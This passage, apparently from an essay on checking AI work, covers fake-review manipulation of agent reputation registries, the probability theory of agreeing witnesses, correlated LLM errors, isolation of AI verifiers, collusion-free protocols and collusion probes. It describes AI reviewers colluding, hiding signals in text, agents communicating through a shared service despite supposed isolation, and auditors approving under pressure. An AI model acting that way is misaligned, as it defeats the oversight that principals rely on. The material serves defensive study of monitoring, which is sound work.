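A shared source of money does not prove that one party controls the accounts, because a platform that opens accounts for its customers could leave the same trace. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. They also found that the largest groups moved across many agents while reusing the same scores and labels, which is hard to explain as the work of independent customers. The method would also miss an attacker who funds each account separately.

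The costs in the table do not depend on the funding analysis. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, and a single top rating lifts the median agent's average past 90. The registry also accepts numbers far outside the usual 0 to 100 scale. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about minus 155,000 would have brought its average to zero. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, although that was 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

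At most 1.3 per cent of the feedback on any of the three blockchains came with evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence and limiting the influence of each funding group instead of each account. Proof of payment would raise the cost of a fake review, but two accounts with the same owner can pay each other and lose only the transaction fees.

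Newer proposals measure trust from a chosen starting point. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, each agent follows paths of endorsement outward from itself, and its own refusal to rely on another agent overrides anyone else's endorsement. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow directly. It starts from a set of agents assumed to be honest and gives each link a capacity in money. A buyer can pay a seller only if links between them have enough unused capacity, which the system reserves until the buyer gives feedback. A good review releases the capacity and strengthens the buyer's link to the seller, while a bad one destroys the capacity. At any moment, honest buyers can have no more at risk than the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

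Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. The limit held, while two policies that added up feedback from all accounts authorised 10,000 times as much. The test confirms that the software enforces the limit, but it cannot show how much capacity honest agents would extend to dishonest ones in a real market. The protection also blocks honest trade where links are scarce. On a network of 1,055 accounts that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transactions, 44 per cent of attempted payments exceeded what the links could carry under any routing. In denser simulated networks, nearly all payments went through. Links between agents are scarce in practice. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely review one another and that most feedback comes from ordinary accounts.

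The limit caps the amount at risk at one time, not total losses. A dishonest seller can do good work to earn more capacity and then start cheating. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if buyers fail to notice bad work before the feedback deadline, the system releases the capacity and the seller can cheat them again. Verification is especially vulnerable because a company that buys a false approval of its payments program may not find the flaw until long after the deadline.

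## When agreement between verifiers is evidence

A principal who knows that its verifiers are separate parties must still decide how much weight to give their agreement. Three reviewers who all approve a program may each have found it sound, but they may also share a blind spot or be colluding. The less likely they would have been to all approve a flawed program, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides. Philosophers worked out much of the theory in debates about the testimony of court witnesses.

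### Lewis and BonJour on agreeing witnesses

According to the *coherence theory of justification*, beliefs are justified because they support one another, and no belief needs a justification of its own. A principal who trusts verifiers because they approve one another is reasoning in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard objection that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The two pairs of units that condemned each other were an example. Agreement among witnesses seemed to offer coherence theorists an answer, because several witnesses who agree can be convincing even when nobody would believe any one of them alone.

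In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story becomes highly probable, because false witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one. But he insisted that each witness must start with some credibility, however slight. Laurence BonJour, defending the coherence theory in 1985, replied that they need none. As long as the witnesses are "genuinely independent of each other", he wrote, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if everyone knows they are habitual liars.

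A *likelihood ratio* makes the dispute precise by measuring how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound programs and 20 per cent of unsound ones, its approval has a ratio of 4.5 and raises even odds that a program is sound to 4.5 to 1. A report from a witness with no credibility has a ratio of 1, because the witness is equally likely to make the claim whether it is true or false.

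Lewis's requirement follows in one step if the reports are *independent given the truth*. This means that once it is settled whether the claim is true, hearing one report does not change the chance of the other. The probability of getting both reports is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply too. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports:

P(E₁, E₂ | A) / P(E₁, E₂ | not A) = [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)] = 1 × 1 = 1

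Agreement between witnesses is evidence only if each witness already has some credibility. A hundred witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 1 are no better than none, but fifty independent witnesses with a ratio of just 1.1 have a combined ratio of about 117.

Michael Huemer published the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. In *Can we trust our memories?* (2004), Olsson and Shogenji judged Lewis's negative thesis "essentially correct", apart from a slight flaw in his account of independence. They were more cautious about his positive thesis, that agreement between slightly credible witnesses makes a story probable enough to rely on. They found that this thesis depends on the Principle of Indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely unless there is reason to favour one. Lewis had described a false witness's story as "one out of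 so very large a number of equally possible choices", but if one false story is much more tempting than the rest, false witnesses may well agree on it.

BonJour's view is still strongly intuitive, and a case in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* shows why. There are ten equally likely suspects, and several witnesses independently accuse Smith. We have no more reason to think the witnesses truthful than to think them liars. Liars could have accused any of nine innocent people, so it would be surprising if they all chose Smith.

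These witnesses have plenty of credibility in Lewis's sense. Suppose each is equally likely to always tell the truth or to always lie by picking a false name at random. A witness will then accuse Smith with probability 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/18, if he is innocent. One accusation therefore has a ratio of 9 and raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 50 per cent. Roche credits Shogenji and Olsson with pointing out that a witness with a ratio of 1 would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

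The same calculation works for witnesses who usually lie. If four in five are liars, one accusation has a ratio of 2.25 and raises the probability of guilt from 10 to only 20 per cent, so it is still probably false. Five independent accusations raise the probability to 86 per cent. BonJour was right that agreement can make a story probable even when each witness is probably lying, but, as Lewis argued, each report must favour the truth at least a little.

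Smith's accusers were convincing because they could have chosen many false names, which made their agreement surprising. Verifiers who only approve or reject have just one way to be wrong. If each verifier is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, its approval has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and any number of independent approvals from such verifiers provides no evidence.

### Agreement on details

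Verifiers can restore some of that surprise by reporting details. Suppose two reviewers examine 100-line programs and report a flaw in every one, naming the line. The claim that a program is flawed then has a ratio of 1 on its own. But if a program does contain a flaw, each reviewer names the right line half the time and otherwise picks a line at random, and if it doesn't, both pick at random. They will name the same line in about 26 per cent of flawed programs and 1 per cent of sound ones, so agreement on a line has a ratio of about 26.

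The proof does not rule this out, because the two reports are not independent given only that the program is flawed. Both reviewers tend to name the particular line where the flaw is. Lewis's requirement still applies to the detail, since each reviewer is far more likely to name line 37 when the flaw is there. Reviewers who always chose lines at random would agree just as often on sound programs as on flawed ones.

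Huemer came to think that his proof did not refute the coherence theory, as he explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* on his blog, Fake Nous. He had assumed that the witnesses were independent to exclude cases in which the second simply repeats the first, but a weaker condition is enough to exclude them. Once the first witness has made a claim, the second must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Huemer showed that under this condition, two reports that each have no effect alone on the claim's probability can still raise it together.

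This first repair oddly implies that the program is more likely to be sound if both verifiers withhold approval. Suppose one verifier's approval does not change the probability that the program is sound when the other's verdict is unknown, but approval from both raises it. Then approval from only one must lower it. The probability also stays the same if one verifier withholds approval and the other's verdict is unknown, so it must rise if both withhold approval.

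Huemer avoids this by reinterpreting what it means for a witness to have no credibility. On his new reading, a report has no effect on the probability when the other witness fails to back it up. That removes the odd consequence, but it means that a report raises the probability before anyone knows what the other witness said, because the other might agree. Lewis required only that a report raise the probability in this way. Huemer concludes that probability theory alone does not refute the coherence theory, though he still finds the theory implausible.

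Others defend BonJour without relying on probabilities. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses a model that scores hypotheses by how well they fit together as explanations. With one witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" score the same because they explain the report equally well. With several witnesses, truth-telling scores higher. But the evidence Poston gives the model includes a statement that the witnesses had no observed contact.

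BonJour's argument also holds only as long as "we are confident" that the witnesses are independent. A principal must get that confidence from something other than the reviewers' word, since colluding reviewers would also claim to be independent. They could agree in advance to report a flaw in line 37, whether or not there is one.

### How a small chance of collusion limits unanimous approval

Even when collusion is unlikely, the possibility of it sharply reduces what unanimous approval can show. Suppose each verifier approves sound work with probability 0.9 and unsound work with probability 0.2, independently of the others. But there is also a 5 per cent chance that all of them are colluding and approve everything. With *n* verifiers, the likelihood ratio of unanimous approval is

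(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Verifiers, all approving | Ratio with no chance of collusion | Ratio with a 5% chance of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 91 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 410 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 7.6 |
| 20 | 12 trillion | 3.3 |

The ratio can never exceed 20, however many verifiers the principal consults. Sound work has at most a 100 per cent chance of unanimous approval, and unsound work has at least a 5 per cent chance, because there is a 5 per cent chance that the verifiers are colluding and would approve it. If the chance of collusion were 20 per cent, the ratio could not exceed 5.

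The ratio falls after four verifiers because honest verifiers sometimes reject sound work. Ten honest verifiers would all approve a sound program only 35 per cent of the time, while ten colluders would always approve it. As the group grows, collusion therefore becomes a better explanation of unanimity. For a program with even odds of being sound, the probability that the verifiers are colluding is 14 per cent after four approvals, 23 per cent after ten and 46 per cent after twenty. More accurate verifiers would prevent most of the fall in the ratio. If each honest verifier approved 99 per cent of sound work, the ratio after ten approvals would be about 18, just below the ceiling.

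A shared blind spot has almost the same effect as collusion. If 5 per cent of flawed programs contain a flaw that none of the verifiers can detect, three approvals have a ratio of 12.7, and again adding verifiers cannot raise it above 20.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They used an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52 per cent of the time, and estimated from it that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. They then supposed that one line-up in 100 is so biased that each witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt is 50 per cent beforehand, it peaks below 95 per cent, with three unanimous witnesses. On these figures, thirteen unanimous witnesses would leave it at about 52 per cent. Even if only one line-up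 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues also applied the idea to a test used in cryptography to check whether a large number is prime. Each round catches a non-prime with probability at least 3/4, so 64 rounds should miss one with probability at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month on a computer without error correction, which exceeds the chance of missing a non-prime after 21 rounds. The remaining 43 rounds add almost no security, because they all run on the same altered program.

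Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues calculated that refusing to convict on a unanimous vote would substantially reduce false convictions if some trials were biased, but they noted that judges who talk to one another are not independent.

The same rule would help the principal, but only against colluders who do not know about it. If nine of ten verifiers approve and one rejects, the vote cannot have come from colluders who approve everything. The ratio is about 95,000, which makes this vote far more convincing than ten approvals. But colluders who knew the rule could have one member reject every program. If they always did, the ratio for the same vote would be only about 8. Colluders therefore have good reason to stage a disagreement, as the corrupt auditors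 did when they condemned one another.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before AI models could review work. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and when their outputs differ, the system accepts the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs will fail independently.

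Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, used 27 versions of one program to test whether separately written versions fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that programmers at two universities wrote the versions independently from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable by itself, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than if the failures had been independent. Jack Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, writes that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same data. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

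Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. A system can still gain from voting between versions when their failures overlap, so the experiment does not show that voting is useless. But multiplying the versions' separate failure rates does not give the size of the gain.

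The gain is also hard to measure in life-critical systems, where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability these systems need. Suppose each of two versions fails on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in 10 billion. Confirming this would take tens of billions of tests, and engineers who could run that many could measure the whole system's reliability directly, without assuming independence.

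Cost was another obstacle, since writing a program five times costs about five times as much as writing it once. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made code cheap enough for people to start experimenting with multiple versions again. But five versions from one model all have the same author, while the 1986 versions were at least written by different people.

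### How often AI models make the same mistake

A second approval is weaker evidence if the second verifier tends to miss whatever the first one missed. In the earlier example, each verifier approves 20 per cent of unsound work, so a second independent approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the second verifier instead approves 60 per cent of the unsound work that the first approved, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A principal can find that 60 per cent rate only by examining work that it knows, on other grounds, to be unsound.

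*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures something similar with multiple-choice tests, namely how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree 12.7 per cent of the time, but the average pair agreed 42.3 per cent. In another dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

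These figures undermine the Principle of Indifference that Lewis's argument relied on. When two models are wrong about a ten-option question, they agree about as often as if there were only two or three wrong answers. Asking verifiers for details therefore helps less than the example of line 37 suggests. Two models may object to the same harmless line because it looks like a common mistake.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even after allowing for shared developers. On the four-option questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

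Some of this agreement may have causes other than similar training. Test writers make the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests tempting, so people who had never met might also choose the same ones. And if the answer key contains mistakes, the best models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike in their errors than they are. A tempting flaw would mislead a panel of verifiers whatever had made it tempting, but errors in the key would make the problem look worse than it is.

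*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are, allowing for the fact that good models often agree simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will match on 82 per cent. An existing measure divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the models match on 91 per cent, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The paper refines this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. On the refined measure, called CAPA, models with independent errors score 0, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

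Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. They also warned that using a different architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse.

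Both groups found that shared mistakes distort models' judgments of one another. Kim and colleagues used a model's answers in place of the answer key and found that the model overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. In Goel and colleagues' tests, nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This can happen without any intent to favour similar models.

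These two studies used models that are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also finds strong dependence. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the votes did not show which model was right.

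A vote can be less accurate than its best member simply because the other voters are weaker, so that comparison does not prove that the errors were correlated. But if fifteen models were each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 95 per cent of questions. Either most of the fifteen were less than 70 per cent accurate, or they tended to fail on the same questions. The 87 per cent figure is evidence for the second explanation.

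*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The researchers put the typical correlation for people at 0.1 to 0.3. The models' correlation barely changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

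At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd to as many as 5.

These figures may overstate the contrast with people. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so their errors would correlate even if the forecasters had nothing in common. The range for people comes from earlier research, which may have used questions with fewer surprising outcomes.

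### What diversity buys

Using models from different developers helps, but not much. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 8. A typical pair that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time. Choosing models that differ in both therefore removes roughly a third of the agreement beyond chance. In the four-option dataset, sharing a developer added only 2 points.

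Different data and training might do more, but these studies provide little direct evidence of that. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. This suggests that a less capable verifier can be useful if it has information the others lack.

A different method of checking is more promising because it need not share the models' habits. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, written for organisations that use AI agents, recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside models with different training histories. Although this is advice and not a measurement, the yen mistake in the payments program shows the reason for it. A script that makes a test payment of 500 yen and compares the amounts is much cruder than any of the three reviewers, but it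 would catch the mistake because it does not rely on recognising familiar code.

Such a check could raise the likelihood ratio substantially. With a 5 per cent chance that every verifier fails together, three approvals have a ratio of 12.9, and adding more verifiers of the same kind never raises it above 13.1. If a different method cuts the chance of a common failure to 1 per cent, three approvals have a ratio of about 41, and the limit set by common failure alone rises from 20 to 100.

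Diversity among verifiers protects against collusion only if it makes them less likely to act together. Preventing verifiers from exchanging messages would make it harder for them to collude, but it wouldn't stop models that share a blind spot from making the same mistake. A low correlation between verifiers' past errors is good evidence against a shared blind spot on the kind of work tested, but much weaker evidence against collusion, because colluders can answer test questions honestly.

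## Keeping verifiers from coordinating

Detectives question two suspects in separate rooms so that neither can hear the other's answers. Suspects who invented an alibi may have agreed on the restaurant where they had dinner, but not on who sat facing the door. If they were questioned together, the second could repeat the first's answer, but in separate rooms each has to guess. If each picks at random from four plausible answers to each of ten such questions, all ten answers will match only about once in a million interrogations.

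A principal can question verifiers in the same way. *Isolation* means verifiers cannot exchange information about a case while they judge it. Isolation alone does not make their agreement convincing, because liars can rehearse beforehand, and two copies of one AI model may invent the same detail without any contact. The principal also needs questions that would expose even a well-rehearsed lie.

### Why isolated liars contradict each other

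A *prover* is an untrusted party that tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) gave the checker two provers to question instead of one. The provers may agree on any strategy and share a list of random numbers in advance. Once the questioning starts, they cannot send each other messages or see each other's exchanges with the checker. In one of the paper's examples, a bank customer proves her identity by inserting two cards into a machine that then prevents them from communicating.

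In the payments case, the reviewers would be the provers and the company the checker. Suppose reviewers A and B claim that the program charges 500 yen for a certain order, when it would charge 50,000. The program takes 1,000 steps to reach its result, and a complete log would list the values it holds before and after each step. The company picks a step at random and asks A for the values just before and just after it. It then asks B for the values at one of those two moments, chosen at random.

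The company rejects the claim if B's answer differs from A's, or if the program would not take the step that A describes. If the company picked the first step, it also checks A's starting values against the order. If it picked the last, it checks that the final charge is 500 yen.

B hears only one question per round, so the reviewers' plan for B amounts to a complete log written beforehand. That log must contain an error, because 1,000 correct steps from the real order would lead to a charge of 50,000 yen. If the company picks the step with the error and A gives the answers in the log, the company will see the mistake. If A corrects the step, at least one of A's two answers will differ from the log, and the company has at least an even chance of asking B the question where they differ.

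The company therefore has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching the lie in each round. Over 20,000 rounds, the reviewers have at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping detection. A proof system has *soundness* if any strategy for getting a false claim accepted has at most a small, stated probability of success.

Advance planning does not threaten soundness, because every log that A and B could prepare contains an error. But talking during a round does, because B could tell A which moment the company had asked about, and together they could make up a valid step for that round without keeping to any log. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, describe a check of this kind, in which the checker puts all its questions to one prover and repeats a random one to the other. They point out that the provers may talk between rounds,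 because each new round has the same minimum chance of catching them whatever they said before.

### How much isolation adds

The company could read a log of 1,000 steps faster than it could ask 20,000 rounds of questions. Two provers become useful when a proof is too long to read. Computer scientists measure the benefit by which problems a checker with limited time can settle with the provers' help.

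*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. It includes working out who wins many board games with a limited number of moves, because a computer can try one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory.

*NEXP* is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. For example, a short formula might describe a network with 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the question might be whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no two linked points match. A list of each point's colour would prove that the answer is yes, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

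Babai and colleagues proved that two isolated provers can convince a checker with only moderate time of any true claim in NEXP. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already shown in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that such provers can establish only claims in NEXP. Adding a third prover does not help, according to Ben-Or and colleagues.

With a single prover, the checker can verify exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result that Babai and colleagues credit to the combined work of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir. Two provers who can talk freely during the questioning are equivalent to a single prover, since one prover could give all the answers that the pair would give. Letting the provers communicate therefore reduces the problems the checker can verify from NEXP to PSPACE. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

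The simple check on the log would fail for a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, because the company would almost never pick the one false entry. Babai and colleagues solved this by having the provers treat the entries as values of a polynomial, a formula built from sums and products. The checker asks for the polynomial's values at many points outside the original list. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so one false entry changes nearly all the answers. Much of their proof deals with testing whether the provers' answers come from such a polynomial, or something close to it.

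The theorem allows the provers unlimited computing power, and even honest provers may need exponential time to answer the checker's questions. No AI model can do that much computation for large problems. The method also requires a mathematically exact claim, such as what a program outputs for a given order, so it can't be applied to a claim like "Reviewer B is trustworthy."

The result still makes isolation a useful outside premise. Diagnosis by mutual testing required an honest majority, but here both provers may be dishonest and may have planned together for years. The principal only needs to know that they cannot communicate now, and it may be able to check this by examining the room instead of asking them.

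Provers can coordinate even when they cannot exchange ordinary messages. Babai and colleagues note that the timing of an answer could carry information, and that the checker can prevent this by fixing the order and time of every message in advance. Provers who share entangled quantum particles can also coordinate their answers in ways that advance planning alone does not allow. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (Ito and Vidick, 2012) showed that a suitable set of questions still works against such provers.

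### Messages that leave no room for a signal

In a two-prover proof, each prover communicates only with the checker. Many other schemes let verifiers see one another's messages, as when a panel discusses a program before voting. A verifier can then hide a signal in a message the scheme requires it to send, because any choice between acceptable messages can convey information to an accomplice.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat asked in *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005) whether rules for exchanging messages could rule out such signals. Their main example was poker without a trusted dealer, in which two players who secretly share information about their hands have a large advantage. Earlier cryptographic methods limited the damage colluders could do but assumed they could always communicate.

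They started by defining the best possible outcome, in which each player sits in a cage that blocks all signals and communicates only with a perfectly honest dealer. The players may still plan beforehand, compare notes afterwards, and learn what they can from one another's bets. A protocol is *collusion-free* if it gives them no opportunity to coordinate beyond these. Dishonest players can still cheat, but each has to act as independently as the game allows.

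Secure protocols need randomness because encrypted messages must be unpredictable, but randomness also gives players a choice of messages, which can carry a hidden signal. Lepinski and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can detect such a signal once there is enough randomness. They found that dividing the protocol into two stages can prevent it.

In the first stage, before the deal, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. They can hide signals in this stage, but they have no cards to talk about yet. In the second stage, they play the game and send every message to the whole table. Apart from real moves such as bets, each player has exactly one acceptable message at each step. The others cannot predict this message but can verify it, and they stop the game if they receive anything else.

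Each player proves that a message is correct without revealing the secret numbers behind it, using a type of proof that has only one acceptable form. The method would fail if an accomplice already knew the player's secret key, so at the end of the first stage the players give one another random strings in sealed envelopes. Everyone puts their envelopes on the table before anyone receives one. As long as one player is honest, each key depends on a string that no accomplice could have predicted.

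The construction needs physical envelopes, a standard cryptographic assumption that certain functions are hard to reverse without a secret, a game with a limited number of stages, and moves that everyone can see. Lepinski and colleagues proved that no general method could do without the envelopes, the limit on stages or the visible moves. In one variant of poker, players see how many cards an opponent exchanges but not which ones, which makes a collusion-free version impossible.

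Even if all these conditions hold, players can still signal to each other by coughing, winking or timing their messages. Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, argued that closing such physical channels would be daunting, since the organisers would have to control marks on the envelopes and even their temperature. They proposed instead to send every message through a *mediator*, which adds its own randomness before passing it on. This removes any hidden signal, so the protocol no longer needs to limit players to one acceptable message.

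This first version covered only two basic tasks between two parties. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extended the method to any joint computation by any number of parties. The mediator works out each message together with its sender and gives each of the other parties a different sealed version of it. The first version also let parties signal by choosing when to quit, which could convey about ten bits in a protocol of 1,000 rounds. The later version reduces this to one bit, so the others learn at the end that somebody quit but not who or when.

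A dishonest mediator could carry messages between colluders, although the computation would keep its ordinary guarantees of privacy and correctness. The mediator is therefore another party that must be trusted. It may be easier to trust than an AI reviewer because its task is simple, and Alwen, shelat and Visconti thought that an ordinary internet router could perform it. People can also act as mediators. When an Israeli health fund held an auction among insurance companies, it searched the bidders for phones and seated them in separate rooms, and an auctioneer walked from room to room collecting bids.

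These methods are much harder to apply to AI reviewers that write in ordinary language. Language models can hide information in text that looks normal, and no rule could specify a single acceptable wording for a code review. The company could restrict each reviewer to a verdict and a line number, delivered at a fixed time. That would leave little room for signals, but the company would also lose the reasoning that helps people judge whether an objection is sound.

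### When isolation fails

A principal can wrongly believe that its AI systems are isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of tests in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. They communicated through a shared service for installing software, which was not designed to keep its users apart.

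These agents were not acting as verifiers, but a panel of AI reviewers could have the same kind of gap in its isolation. Running the reviewers in separate conversations on separate machines does not isolate them if they share a service where one can store something that another can read. The company would need to examine everything the reviewers can reach.

Isolating a verifier from the component it judges also matters. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment in which AI auditors assessed decisions that the evidence did not quite support. Of the 25 auditors that received no reply from the audited AI, none approved the decision. When the audited AI could answer the objections, 12 per cent of auditors switched from objecting to approving without any new evidence. Reminding them to stay independent reduced this to 4 per cent.

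If the true rate without a reply had also been 12 per cent, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no false approvals in 25 cases. The experiment is therefore suggestive at best. A component under review is also sometimes right, and cutting off replies would stop it from pointing to evidence that the verifier missed.

### Looking for collusion from outside

Competition authorities cannot keep rival companies in separate rooms, so they try to deter collusion and detect it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort the methods that people use into five groups and propose a counterpart of each for AI:

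| Method | Use among people | Proposed use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans | Lower scores, loss of tools or exclusion |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first member of a cartel to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screening bids for odd patterns | Logging all messages and auditing at random |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Limited communication and a mix of models |
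| Governance | Independent observers and staff rotation | Outside audits and rotation of models |

Most entries in the AI column are proposals. One exception is a simulation of price-setting programs, in which collusion fell almost to zero as the designers increased the penalty for pricing above the market average. The designers could see every price, but a principal who relies on verifiers usually cannot tell which approvals are false, and so does not know which to penalise.

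Leniency for members who inform works well against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European cartel to which it belonged. Human informers can hand over emails and records, which investigators can examine without trusting the informer. But Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might make false accusations to collect the reward, and that their reports might be hard to verify. Without evidence that investigators can check, accepting an accusation still means trusting a member of the group.

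Idowu and colleagues consider the fundamental challenge of monitoring to be telling coordination from correlation. The company faced the same difficulty in telling collusion from a shared blind spot. Stricter monitoring would also penalise more honest cooperation.

### Looking inside the models

An alternative is to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small statistical classifier that detects a pattern in these activations. Researchers had reported that probes could distinguish colluding groups of AI agents from honest ones almost perfectly. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the probes were mostly detecting something other than collusion.

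They simulated 2,500 committee discussions, most of them among copies of one model, Qwen3-14B. The agents had to choose between two options, one of which the evidence favoured. In some discussions, a hidden group had instructions to steer the committee towards the other option without anyone noticing. In another 1,476 simulations, boards reviewed software changes, and the colluders tried to get a flawed change approved.

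Earlier tests had scored each discussion after the vote, when the outcome revealed the colluders. Mohsin and Rahman show the effect with a rule that flags any discussion in which someone voted for the wrong option. They measured a detector's success as the chance that it scores a random colluding discussion higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The rule scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every attempt at collusion before the vote, whether or not it succeeded.

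Another flaw in the earlier tests was that every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. A probe they trained by the published method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers, scoring 0.46. Their version of a second published detector flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

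A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the instruction was removed from the text the model was processing. In the software reviews it fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Most of the signal had come from the instruction, and much less from the agents' decision to follow it. Part of the fall may have occurred because removing the instruction produced a type of input that was absent from the probe's training data.

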